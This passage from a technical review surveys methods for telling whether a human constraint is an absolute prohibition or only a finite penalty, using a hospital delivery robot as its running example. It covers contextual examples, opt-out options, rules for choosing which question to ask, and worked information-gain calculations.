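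Closing a route raises the stakes without offering a bonus. Amin and colleagues note that their result for chosen tasks also holds when the learner can change only the environment. If the lift is out and the detour grows from four minutes to twenty, but staff still walk around, the penalty is probably above twenty minutes. If every other route is closed, the only alternative is not to deliver, so the stakes equal the value of the delivery.

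This works only if the closure changes nothing else. Staff may follow different rules in an emergency, so those who enter the ward when the lift fails might not enter it on a normal day to save the same amount of time. People who imagine a broken lift may also answer differently from people who face one.

### Examples labelled in context

The robot can also show people finished plans and ask whether each is good, as long as it records the circumstances. Kumar, Kolb and colleagues (2022) use this kind of evidence to learn hard and soft constraints together in *Learning MAX-SAT from Contextual Examples for Combinatorial Optimisation*.

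The MAX-SAT model describes a plan by a list of true-or-false facts. Of the plans that satisfy every hard constraint, the best is the one with the highest total weight of satisfied soft constraints. The learner has to decide whether each candidate constraint is hard, soft with some weight, or irrelevant. Each example consists of a context, a plan and a label. The context is a temporary restriction, such as a nurse on leave or a closed road, and the label is positive if the plan works well enough in that context.

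A negative label does not show whether a plan broke a hard constraint or was just worse than another plan. When the detour is open, staff would reject a trip through the ward whether the constraint is hard or soft. If the detour is closed, the robot must either go through the ward or leave the blood undelivered. If staff then label the trip through the ward as good, the constraint is soft. If they prefer to leave the blood undelivered, the constraint is either hard or soft with a weight greater than the value of the delivery.

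Within the model, hard and soft constraints can be told apart, whatever the weight, when every possible plan breaks the constraint, for example because the trolley is already in the ward. The best of these plans still counts as good if the constraint is soft, but none does if it is hard. But this test relies on people labelling the best of several bad plans as good. Someone with a penalty of 100 minutes might reject them all, and the robot would again learn only a lower bound on the penalty. Kumar and colleagues did not test such a case, since each context in their experiments supplied two positive examples.

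They prove that the learner can do well in a new context if the old ones are "representative", meaning that any mistake it would make in the new context also shows up in at least one of the old ones. Rosters from a holiday period, when most nurses are away, may not be representative of the rest of the year. Similarly, examples from days when the lift was working may not show what to do when it breaks.

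Their more successful program starts with a random model, repeatedly picks an example that the model gets wrong, and tries changes that could fix the error, such as making a soft constraint hard or altering its weight. In tests on artificial problems, with 100 contexts and four examples from each, about 15 per cent of the plans that the learned model ranked best broke a real hard constraint. The program did worse on every measure when it was not given the contexts. In a similar test, making one label in ten wrong raised the share of top-ranked plans that broke a hard constraint from 16 to 28 per cent.

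Surprisingly, when all the negative examples were plans that broke hard constraints, 49 per cent of the learned model's best plans also broke one. When all of them were allowed but inferior plans, only 15 per cent did, about the same as with a mixture. The learner given only rule-breaking negative examples had fitted its training data perfectly, so those examples evidently left many wrong models possible. This suggests that showing people only rule-breaking plans is a poor way to learn their rules, at least when the learner also has to work out their preferences.

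The guarantee on the quality of the learned plans assumes that breaking a hard constraint has a finite cost. Kumar and colleagues point out that the cost may be infinite where a violation threatens safety, and that their bound then guarantees nothing. Like the limit on rewards in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, this assumption excludes the cases where the difference between a prohibition and a penalty matters most.

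### Letting people refuse every option

If the robot asks a nurse to choose between a route through one ward and a route through another, the nurse has to pick one, even if both are forbidden. The answer reveals only which is less bad. Adding the option "neither is acceptable" lets the nurse reject both.

Marketing researchers have long used such options in conjoint analysis, a method that infers what people value from their choices among products with different features. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues study surveys that ask people which product they prefer and then whether they would actually buy it. They found that people considered their budget when answering the second question but not the first. A limit can thus be missing from people's stated preferences and appear only once they can refuse. But a budget is a limit on what someone can afford, and moral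 or safety rules may work differently.

What a refusal means depends on what happens after it. Campbell and Erdem (2018) note that researchers offer different kinds of opt-out, including "none of these" and keeping what the person has now, but that it is much less clear how these options should be defined. Suppose that, for the robot, "neither" means cancelling a delivery worth 30 minutes. A nurse who picks it over an otherwise quick route through the ward probably puts the penalty above 30 minutes. If the delivery hardly matters, the refusal shows almost nothing. The option to refuse is another way of setting the stakes, so the question should state what the person gives up by refusing.

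The usual analysis also treats refusal as a matter of degree. *None Option/Dual-Response None*, from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, explains that the model gives "None" its own utility weight. A good enough product therefore beats "None" whatever its faults, and several small faults can lead to a refusal as easily as one unacceptable feature. To learn whether the ward is forbidden or only dispreferred, the robot should offer a route through it that is excellent in every other respect.

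A survey can ask about absolute limits more directly. Sawtooth Software's *Sections and Flow for Adaptive CBC Surveys* describes a procedure in which people mark a few products at a time as "a possibility" or not. The program then asks whether any of the features they have consistently avoided is unacceptable. It lets them name only one each time, because earlier research suggested that people are too quick to call a very undesirable feature unacceptable.

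This is a sensible way to find candidates for a prohibition, since past avoidance supports each of them. But once someone has called a feature unacceptable, the program leaves it out of every later product, so the survey can't show whether a much lower price would have changed the person's mind. A robot could use the same procedure to list places that may be forbidden, but it should then ask whether the person would still rule out each one if avoiding it meant giving up much more.

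### "Failed" as a separate answer

A learner that asks only which of two trials was better cannot tell a poor trial from an unacceptable one. In *C-GLISp*, a method for tuning controllers, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) also ask whether a trial was feasible and whether its result was satisfactory. For example, a controller that makes a car unstable is infeasible, while one that gives a rough but stable ride may be feasible but unsatisfactory. The program fits a separate model to each kind of answer.

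This keeps the two kinds of answer separate in the data, but the program combines them when it picks the next trial. It adds up the estimated performance, a bonus for exploring, and weighted penalties for the chance that the trial will be infeasible or unsatisfactory, so it can pick a promising enough trial despite a high chance of infeasibility. That may be fine in a simulation, where the point is to learn, but a hospital robot would need to treat the feasibility model as a limit rather than a penalty.

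*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) uses a simpler scheme, in which people compare pairs of trials and can report any trial as a crash. The program then adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed trial loses to every successful one. In simulated tests where about half of the possible settings counted as failures, this cut the crash rate from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial when the program compared each new trial with the best so far. Performance improved slightly. On a real pendulum that the controller had to swing upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with crash reports and 8 of 20 without them.

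However, Menn and colleagues let people report a "crash" for trials they strongly dislike, so the label doesn't necessarily mean "forbidden". One user reported three crashes because a small wheeled robot turned too slowly. The artificial comparisons show that a crash is worse than any success so far, which a large enough penalty would also explain. If a nurse reports "failed" after the robot enters the ward to save four minutes, the report doesn't show whether the nurse would say the same if the robot had saved forty minutes.

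Another approach is to ask people directly whether a state is forbidden or dispreferred. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), a person balancing several goals states a soft and a hard bound for each. The learner treats these as noisy observations of the bounds that would suit the person best, and the person can revise one bound at a time. Such answers distinguish the two types without high stakes, assuming people use "hard" to mean that no gain would justify crossing the bound.

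People seem to want both categories. *U-Define* (2026) describes a tool that lets users mark rules as hard or soft for a planner based on a language model. Users found it less useful and less satisfying when it offered only hard rules. One user complained that the tool had given a plan five stars although "it also broke some hard rules". A good overall score can hide a violation if users have no separate way to report it. This doesn't show that users would keep following their hard rules if doing so required large sacrifices.

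### Asking how much worse

A person can also grade the difference between two options. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, by Papadimitriou and Brown, does this with groups of demonstrations. The person sorts them into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and says how the gaps between the groups compare. The learner then models the probability that a route i from a better group beats a route j from a worse one as

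P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) − m]))

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the average rewards per step on the two routes, and m is the margin between their groups. With a larger margin, the rewards must be further apart to explain the same preference. The learner tries different margins until the gaps between the groups' average rewards roughly match the ratios the person gave.

In one simulation, a point had to reach a goal while avoiding two regions, with penalties of 10 and 100. Given 60 demonstrations in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), the method correctly found that both regions carried penalties. Its estimates improved significantly when it was also given the information that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones.

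Suppose a nurse ranks a smooth trip by the hospital robot first, a trip with a five-minute hold-up second, and a trip through the ward that is as fast as the smooth one third. If the nurse says that the gap between second and third is four times the gap between first and second, the ward carries a penalty of 25 minutes. The robot has learned this without anyone facing or imagining a 25-minute detour. It had to know the penalty for the hold-up, just as the method assumes that the learner already knows the ordinary task reward.

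The nurse's answer gives the size of a penalty but cannot establish that the ward is forbidden, because the method treats every constraint as soft. Any ratio, even a thousand to one, becomes a finite penalty. If the nurse replies that no number is large enough, that is good evidence of a prohibition, but the model has no way to record it.

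## How should the learner choose which question to ask next?

Staff avoid many places in a hospital, and the delivery robot could ask whether it may enter any of them to avoid a detour of any given length. Nobody will answer hundreds of these questions, so the robot needs a rule for ranking them. Researchers mostly rank questions by expected information gain, expected value of information or minimax regret.

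### Three selection rules

Let θ stand for everything the robot is unsure of, q for a question and y for its answer. Expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty about θ:

EIG(q) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, q]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. An equivalent formula is usually easier to compute:

EIG(q) = H[y | q] − E_θ H[y | θ, q]

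The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot knew θ, because people sometimes answer carelessly.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, used this rule to learn rewards. In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights and forgets to specify that she dislikes overnight ones, because the best flight in the training data happens to leave by day. She is then asked to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight, and her choice reveals the dislike. In simulations with 20 questions each, questions chosen for their information gain did substantially better than random ones, and building each question one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random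 questions. But the method learns only rewards, so it would record a finite penalty even for someone who would never fly overnight at any price, since that person would give the same answer as Alice.

Expected value of information measures how much better the robot's plans will be, on average, once it has the answer:

EVOI(q) = E_y [ max over π of E[V(π, θ) | y] ] − max over π of E[V(π, θ)]

V(π, θ) is the value of policy π if θ is true. Under this rule, a question has value only if some answer would change what the robot does. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use this to narrow the search for questions. If the robot asks a person to pick the best of k choices, it can offer only complete policies without losing any value.

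Minimax regret does without probabilities. Let u(q, θ) be the value of the policy that the robot ends up following if it asks q and the truth is θ. The maximum regret of q is the most that the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′:

MR(q) = max over q′ and θ of [ u(q′, θ) − u(q, θ) ]

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a household robot that has to find out what it may disturb. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

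These rules can lead to different questions even in a small case. Suppose the robot has three deliveries tomorrow, each with a possible shortcut, and can ask about only one shortcut. It takes a shortcut only if someone has said yes to it.

| Shortcut | Chance of a yes | Minutes saved | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (minutes) | Maximum regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linen store | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 30 |
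| Kitchen | 0.9 | 10 | 0.47 | 9.0 | 30 |
| Ward | 0.05 | 30 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 10 |

If the robot chooses by information gain, it asks about the linen store, because yes and no are about equally likely, although a yes would save only two minutes. If it chooses by value of information, it asks about the kitchen, where a yes is likely and would save ten minutes. If it chooses by minimax regret, it asks about the ward. The chance of a yes there is only 5%, but if staff would have said yes, the robot loses thirty minutes by not asking.

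A robot with reliable probabilities and a known list of deliveries should probably choose its questions by value of information. If its probabilities are guesses, it can use minimax regret, which doesn't rely on them. When the robot doesn't know what it will be delivering next month, information gain makes more sense because it doesn't depend on a list of deliveries.

The learner can use one rule to choose questions and another to choose actions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, reports that policies that minimise the maximum regret did much better, when scored against the true rewards, than policies that maximise the worst-case value. With one of its methods for choosing questions, "halve largest gap", the learner asks about the reward with the widest range of possible values and calculates regret only to decide when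 to stop.

### Adaptive Constraint Learning

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner et al., 2022) studies a learner that knows the reward but not the constraint. The learner has a finite list of options, such as different controllers for a self-driving car, each described by a vector x of n features. The reward r(x) and the constraint value g(x) are both weighted sums of these features, and an option is feasible if g(x) is zero or less. When the learner tries an option, it gets a noisy measurement of g(x). It must find the feasible option with the highest reward, and it may try infeasible ones during the search because the trials take place in simulation.

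Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning, keeps an interval from l(x) to u(x) that very probably contains the true g(x). An option is almost certainly feasible if u(x) is zero or less, and almost certainly infeasible if l(x) is above zero. Let r̄ be the highest reward among the options that are almost certainly feasible. The options still worth asking about are

U = { x : l(x) ≤ 0 < u(x) and r(x) > r̄ }

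The learner only needs to ask about options in the set U, which contains those that might be feasible and, if they are, would beat the best option known to be safe. If staff have already approved a shortcut that saves ten minutes, the robot never needs to ask about one that saves eight on the same trip. Once U is empty, the learner stops and returns the best option it considers feasible.

The width of each interval is proportional to s(x), where

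s(x)² = xᵀ A⁻¹ x

and the matrix A is the sum of xxᵀ over all the trials so far. An option has a small s(x) if the learner has often tried options like it. The algorithm works in rounds, and in each round it divides its trials among the options so that the largest s(x) in U becomes as small as possible. The rounds are long enough for the limit on the intervals' width to halve each time.

This design makes the guarantee provable, but it wastes data because the algorithm discards old measurements at the start of each round. A greedy version keeps all measurements and always tries the option in U with the largest s(x). Its guaranteed intervals are wider because its choice of trials depends on earlier results.

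Lindner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of trials N that any method needs to tell a problem from the most similar one with a different solution:

E[N] ≥ 2 ln(1 / (2.4δ)) · max over x with r(x) ≥ r(x*) of s_λ(x)² / g(x)²

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer, x* is the true best option, and s_λ(x) is the uncertainty that remains when the trials follow the proportions λ. The bound depends only on options at least as rewarding as the best feasible one. It grows with the inverse square of an option's distance from the limit, so halving the distance quadruples the number of trials. The worst-case bound is about 4,200 trials for ten features, a noise level of one, an option 0.1 from the limit and a 5 per cent chance of error. The algorithm matches the worst-case bound up to logarithmic factors.

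In artificial problems, the algorithm did nearly as well as an ideal learner that already knew the constraint and used it to plan its trials. Adding features unrelated to the constraint increased the number of trials that simpler methods needed, but not the number the algorithm needed. Another method, which tried only options already shown to be feasible, got stuck in most of the problems. A hospital robot could get stuck in the same way if it considered only trips it knew were allowed. It can't drive into a ward to see whether anyone objects, so it has to ask about hypothetical trips or show simulated ones.

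### The driving study

The main application was a driving simulator. The car was rewarded for keeping to a target speed, and the constraint combined rules such as usually staying in a lane and not getting too close to other cars. The learner chose controllers from a ready-made set and received simulated yes-or-no feedback on whether each was acceptable.

With its guarantees intact, Adaptive Constraint Learning needed about 100,000 answers, fewer than the other guaranteed methods. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 280 hours. When the researchers tuned the width of the intervals instead of using the value from the theory, the number of answers fell to about 1,000, or just under three hours. The algorithm still found the right controller every time as long as the intervals weren't too narrow, but it was no longer guaranteed to do so. Someone tuning the width for a new problem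 wouldn't know the right controller, so they couldn't check whether the intervals had become too narrow.

The study also compared constraints with penalties in three scenarios. In the original, the car had to keep its speed on an ordinary road. In the second, it had to pull over to the right, and in the third, three vehicles blocked the road. Each scenario needed a different penalty to keep the car within the limit. A penalty suited to the original road was so strong that the car failed to pull over. When the road was blocked, the same penalty was too weak, and the car tried to drive between the other vehicles. The constraint needed no adjustment, and with it the car stopped before the blockage. Even with the smallest penalty that kept it within the limit, the car earned less reward than it did with the constraint.

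Yue and colleagues later found the same pattern in the gridworlds described earlier. But in both studies, the experimenters had decided in advance that the rule was a constraint. "Usually drive in a lane" sounds more like a preference, because most passengers would want the car to leave its lane to avoid hitting someone.

Adaptive Constraint Learning could not discover by itself that it had mistaken a preference for a limit, because it assumes that a limit exists and asks only where it lies. Suppose a passenger calls a ride acceptable whenever its speed makes up for its discomfort. That judgement is also a weighted sum of the features, so the algorithm would fit it as a limit. When the goal changes from keeping speed to pulling over, the passenger starts to weigh something else against discomfort, and the learned limit becomes wrong.

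### Choosing where a demonstration starts and ends

A learner can also ask for demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a method called GP-ACL, in which the learner picks a start and a goal and the demonstrator supplies a path between them. The learner knows that the demonstrator wants a short, smooth path, but not which obstacles the path has to avoid.

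Where a path bends tightly round something, the learner can infer that it is touching the edge of an obstacle. At such a point, the constraint function g equals zero, and the bend shows in which direction the obstacle lies. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to the contact points and directions found so far.
2. It draws several sample functions from this distribution. Each is a plausible constraint, with its own obstacle edges.
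3. On the edge of each sampled obstacle, it finds the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. It picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the real obstacle there.
5. It asks for demonstrations between these starts and goals and adds them to the data.

The fourth step depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie on a line that cuts just inside its edge. If it curves inwards, they should lie on a line at right angles to the edge. Since the learner doesn't know the shape, it tries both.

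Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a method that picks starts and goals at random, testing how well each classified points as safe or unsafe. In three simulated problems with a wheeled vehicle, GP-ACL misclassified 0.04, 0 and 0.44 per cent of 2,500 points, while random choice misclassified 2.1, 0.9 and 5.1 per cent. For a simulated quadcopter, GP-ACL misclassified 0.8 per cent and random choice 5.8 per cent. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles, which the method targets. GP-ACL also did better on a real robot arm with seven joints, but the researchers give no error rates for that test because the arm's space of positions is too large to sample well.

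GP-ACL needs the demonstrator's costs in advance, and it treats any bend in the path that those costs don't explain as the result of a hard obstacle. Staff who merely disliked entering the ward would take the same detour if it was short enough. GP-ACL makes short detours likely because it places the start and goal as close to the uncertain point as it safely can.

Suppose a robot's start and goal are on the edge of a round ward with a radius of 20 metres. Going round instead of straight across adds roughly 12 centimetres if the two points are about ten metres apart, and almost 23 metres if they are on opposite sides. The nearby pair shows precisely where the edge is, but hardly anyone would enter even a mildly disliked ward to save 12 centimetres. To learn whether the ward is forbidden, the robot should ask for the trip from one side to the other, preferably on a day when part of the way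 round is closed.

### Keeping probabilities for whole sets of constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method mentioned earlier, which infers a set of constrained states together with the size of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the program samples pairs of a constraint set and a penalty using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random between candidate pairs and visits each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. When the program gets a new batch of demonstrations, it uses the old posterior as its prior.

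Earlier methods produced a single best guess, so the robot couldn't tell what it was unsure of. With a posterior, the robot can count how many sampled sets contain each place. If 980 of 1,000 sets contain the ward and 510 contain the linen store, a reliable answer about the ward would provide about 0.14 bits of information, and one about the store almost a full bit. Papadimitriou and colleagues list active learning among the main advantages of their approach, along with planning that accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Their method can also learn from incomplete paths and separate actions, so a nurse could answer a question by showing the robot one turn instead of a whole trip.

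Of the methods in this section so far, this one comes closest to treating the type of a state as unknown, since the penalty is part of the posterior. But it infers a single finite penalty shared by all the states in the set. If the set contained a ward with sleeping patients and another with patients who have no immune defences, the robot would have to treat both alike. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, a later version by Papadimitriou and Brown, allows penalties of different sizes, but still no prohibitions.

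### Adding the type of the state to the posterior

To ask about type, the robot needs a variable for it. Let z be "forbidden" or "dispreferred", and let w be the penalty if the ward is dispreferred. Then

P(z, w | D) ∝ P(D | z, w) · P(w | z) · P(z)

The likelihood P(D | z, w) comes from the earlier model of noisily rational choice, with w effectively infinite if z is "forbidden". If the robot also doesn't know the ordinary reward R, the posterior is over R, z and w together.

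Information gain can now refer to different unknowns. Let p be the probability that the ward is forbidden, and let Q(d) be the probability that w is greater than d if the ward is only dispreferred. For people who never err, the expected information about z alone is

EIG_z(d) = h(p + (1 − p)Q(d)) − (1 − p) · h(Q(d))

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is what would be left if it knew the type, since it still wouldn't know the size of the penalty.

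Suppose the robot assigns a one-in-four probability to the ward being forbidden. If the ward is only dispreferred, the penalty follows the exponential prior from the last section, with a mean of ten minutes. The robot can ask whether a nurse would go through the ward to avoid a detour of 7, 11, 40 or 100 minutes. The table shows the value of each question, which depends on what the robot is meant to learn. The "penalty only" column is for a robot that has no type variable and assumes that the ward is dispreferred. The last column is for a robot whose next delivery involves a detour of 40 minutes and which enters the ward only after a yes.

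| Detour in the question | Penalty only (bits) | Type and penalty (bits) | Type only (bits) | Value for the next delivery (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 13.9 |
| 11 minutes | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 17.8 |
| 40 minutes | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 22.6 |
| 100 minutes | less than 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 22.5 |

Each column has its highest value in a different row. A robot without a type variable asks about seven minutes, where it expects yes and no to be about equally likely. It expects to learn almost nothing from asking about 100 minutes, because it is sure that the nurse would go through. For a robot designed to learn the type, the question about 100 minutes is the best of the four.

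Even with the variable added, the robot has to score questions by what they reveal about the type, or by their value for decisions that depend on the type. If it seeks information about everything at once, it picks the eleven-minute question, because the answer reveals a good deal about the size of the penalty. But if the nurse refuses at eleven minutes, the probability that the ward is forbidden rises only from 25 to 50 per cent, whereas a refusal at forty minutes raises it to 95 per cent.

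The question at forty minutes has the highest value of information because its answer settles whether the robot should enter the ward on this delivery. A nurse with a penalty of sixty could say yes at 100 minutes, and the robot would then be wrong to enter the ward to save forty. Minimax regret also favors the question at forty, since no other question could lead to a better decision on this delivery. The difference between the two questions is tiny with the exponential prior, but would be larger with a prior that gives more weight to large penalties.

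The ranking also depends on what the robot believes about penalties before it asks. With the logarithmic prior from the last section, the 100-minute question gives only 0.20 bits of information about the type, because half of the possible penalties are above 100 minutes.

### Published methods that ask about type

The closest published methods come from Zhang, Durfee and Singh's work on household robots. Each feature of the house, such as a clean carpet or a closed door, is either "free" (the robot may change it) or "locked" (the robot must not). The robot knows the reward and what its actions do, but doesn't know whether some features are free or locked. It treats those as locked until someone says otherwise.

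The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe plan and may interrupt its user once, to ask about at most k features. The robot first finds every plan that could be best under some combination of answers. It has no reason to ask about a feature that none of these plans would change. It then looks for the set of k features with the smallest maximum regret.

A simpler, greedy method builds the set step by step, each time adding the features whose status could matter most, and it can choose different questions from the minimax-regret method. In one example, the robot can also ask whether a door is "revertible", meaning that the robot may open it as long as it closes it afterwards. The greedy method asks whether the door is locked and whether it is revertible. The minimax-regret method asks only one question about the door, because closing it takes just one more step, and uses the other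 on the carpet. In tests with ten carpets, the minimax-regret method always found a best set of questions, and the greedy method often did as well when k was small. When queries about two and four carpets were compared, the greedy method fell furthest behind with four-carpet queries when all ten carpets were relevant.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free to change. It then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or shows that none exists, and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

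Their main example has two routes that share one uncertain feature. In the hospital, one route might go through the ward and the linen store, and the other through the ward and the kitchen. Suppose the ward is free with probability 0.5, and the store and kitchen with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the ward first takes only 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A natural alternative is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is the store or the kitchen. This takes 2.24 questions on average.

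To find such questions, the algorithm keeps two lists. One contains the uncertain features on each route: {ward, store} and {ward, kitchen}. If every set on this list has a locked feature, no safe route exists. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked: {ward} and {store, kitchen}. If every set on this list has a free feature, a safe route exists. The algorithm scores a feature by adding its expected progress on the two lists:

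score = P(free) × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + P(locked) × (share of routes that contain it)

The ward scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the ward.

This score can fail when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the ward is free with probability 0.9 and the store and kitchen are each free with probability 0.1, the robot still asks about the ward first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the store and kitchen first, since both are probably locked, would take 2.09. A score that estimates how many questions remain chooses this better order, but it takes more computation. In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores came close to the smallest possible number of questions. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

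Zhang and colleagues give each feature a probability of being locked and update it with the answers, so their method has a variable for type, but it doesn't include a dispreferred type. A nurse who would rather the robot didn't wake the patients, but would let it through with urgent blood, has to answer "free" or "locked". If she answers "free", the robot will go through with clean linen to save a minute, and if she answers "locked", it will never go through. A third label would help only if the question also stated the length of the detour and what the robot is carrying.

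*Active-MoSH*, the tool from *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, lets people state soft and hard bounds and chooses what to show them next. One of its applications is planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer, where a clinician might want less than 513 units of radiation to reach the bladder and insist on less than 601. The tool shows a few plans at a time, chosen so that the best of them is likely to be nearly as good as the best plan overall. This criterion resembles value of information more than information gain.

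The clinician decides which bounds are hard, and the program estimates only their positions. The clinician may still lower even the minimum tumour dose after seeing that it forces too much radiation onto the bladder. A bound that the clinician relaxes when the alternative is bad enough looks more like a large penalty, but the program treats the change as a better estimate of where a hard bound lies.

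Kumar and colleagues' MAX-SAT learner, described earlier, classifies each constraint as hard, soft or irrelevant. However, it learns from examples it is given, and it keeps no probabilities that it could use to choose a question. No published method appears to combine a probability for each of the three types with a rule for choosing questions that distinguish them.

A likely reason is that most researchers separate safety from the task before learning begins. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes two approaches for this. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually starts from a known task reward, and Safe RLHF learns rewards and constraints from people's comparisons but needs different labels for the two. The paper's method instead learns from preferences that mix several unknown objectives, so they don't need to be separated in advance, but it doesn't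 produce questions that would show which objectives people are willing to trade.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to aim questions at gaps in the learner's knowledge. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that has learned some features of a task well from a person's teaching and others badly. They build a prior that directs the robot's questions at the badly learned features, and add an explanation to each question to tell the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, the prior improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions.

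The unknowns in that work are features of a reward, and nobody seems to have tried the same approach when the unknown is whether a state is forbidden or dispreferred. For the ward, the explanation might be that the two routes are equally safe for the cargo and differ only in the forty minutes and the patients on the way.

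## How much can a single answer reveal?

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives the robot at most one bit of information on average. It gives a full bit only if yes and no are equally likely and the answer depends only on what the robot is trying to learn. With k possible answers the maximum is log₂ k bits, so adding "neither" to a choice between two routes raises it from 1 bit to about 1.58.

The ceiling applies to the average over all possible answers, and an individual answer can reveal far more. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the ward is forbidden expects to gain only 0.08 bits from even a perfect question. If the nurse then says yes, the robot has to abandon its near-certain belief that the ward is forbidden.

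### A worked example

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the ward is forbidden. If the ward is only dispreferred, the penalty w is equally likely to be 1, 4, 16 or 64 minutes, so each penalty starts with a probability of 1/8. Suppose also, for now, that staff never make mistakes.

The robot sees a nurse take a two-minute detour. A nurse with a one-minute penalty would have gone through the ward, so the robot rules out that penalty. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 7/8, gives 4/7, or 0.57, for "forbidden" and 1/7 for each of the other three penalties. The robot's uncertainty about whether the ward is forbidden or only penalized falls slightly, from 1 bit to h(4/7) = 0.985 bits. Before the observation, the expected gain was 0.14 bits, but nearly all of that came from the one-in-eight chance that the nurse would walk through.

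The robot now asks whether the nurse would go through the ward to avoid a twenty-minute detour. A nurse with a penalty of 4 or 16 minutes would say yes. That answer has a probability of 2/7 and shows that the ward is dispreferred rather than forbidden. A refusal has a probability of 5/7 and raises the probability of "forbidden" to 4/5, leaving h(4/5) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty. On average, 5/7 × 0.72 = 0.52 bits remain, so the question provides 0.985 − 0.52 = 0.47 bits of information.

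The table gives the same calculation for three detours. Its second and third columns assume that every answer is correct, and the last two show how the information changes when some are wrong.

| Detour in the question | Chance of a yes | Probability of "forbidden" after a refusal | Bits about the type, no errors | Bits, 10% wrong | Bits, 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
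| 20 minutes | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 100 minutes | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

An error-free answer to the question about 100 minutes gives the robot all the information it lacks about the type. It gives none about the size of the penalty, because a yes leaves 4, 16 and 64 minutes equally likely.

### What wrong answers cost

Suppose that one answer in ten is the opposite of what the person wants. At 100 minutes, the robot expects a yes with probability 3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.1 = 0.44, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Errors account for h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of this, which would remain even if the robot knew the type. The answer therefore provides 0.52 bits about the type, about half of what a reliable answer would provide. A refusal now raises the probability of "forbidden" from 0.57 to 0.92 instead of 1. If a quarter of answers are wrong, it rises only to 0.80, the same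 as after a reliable refusal at twenty minutes.

The 100-minute question is the best of the three in every column, so errors that affect all questions equally don't change which one to ask. Another question can be more informative only if people answer the 100-minute question less reliably. If 25 per cent of answers to it are wrong, it gives 0.19 bits, less than half of what the twenty-minute question gives when people always answer correctly. With the twenty-minute question still free of errors, the two are equally informative when about 12 per cent of answers to the 100-minute question are wrong. If people get the twenty-minute question wrong one time in ten, the 100-minute question stays ahead until its error rate reaches about 22 per cent.

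Under noisily rational choice, extreme questions should be easy. People err most when the detour is close to their penalty, and someone with a penalty of 64 minutes would almost never refuse at 100. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population, where mistakes become much more frequent near the true answer. But people may also err because they don't believe in a 100-minute detour inside a hospital, or don't think about it carefully, and errors of that kind could grow with the stakes.

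*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people contradict themselves on moral questions by asking them which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Its two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who answered sets of 60 questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six questions, with the patients and their details in shuffled order. People departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on the controversial questions, but on the uncontroversial ones in the larger study they did so less than 1 per cent of the time on average.

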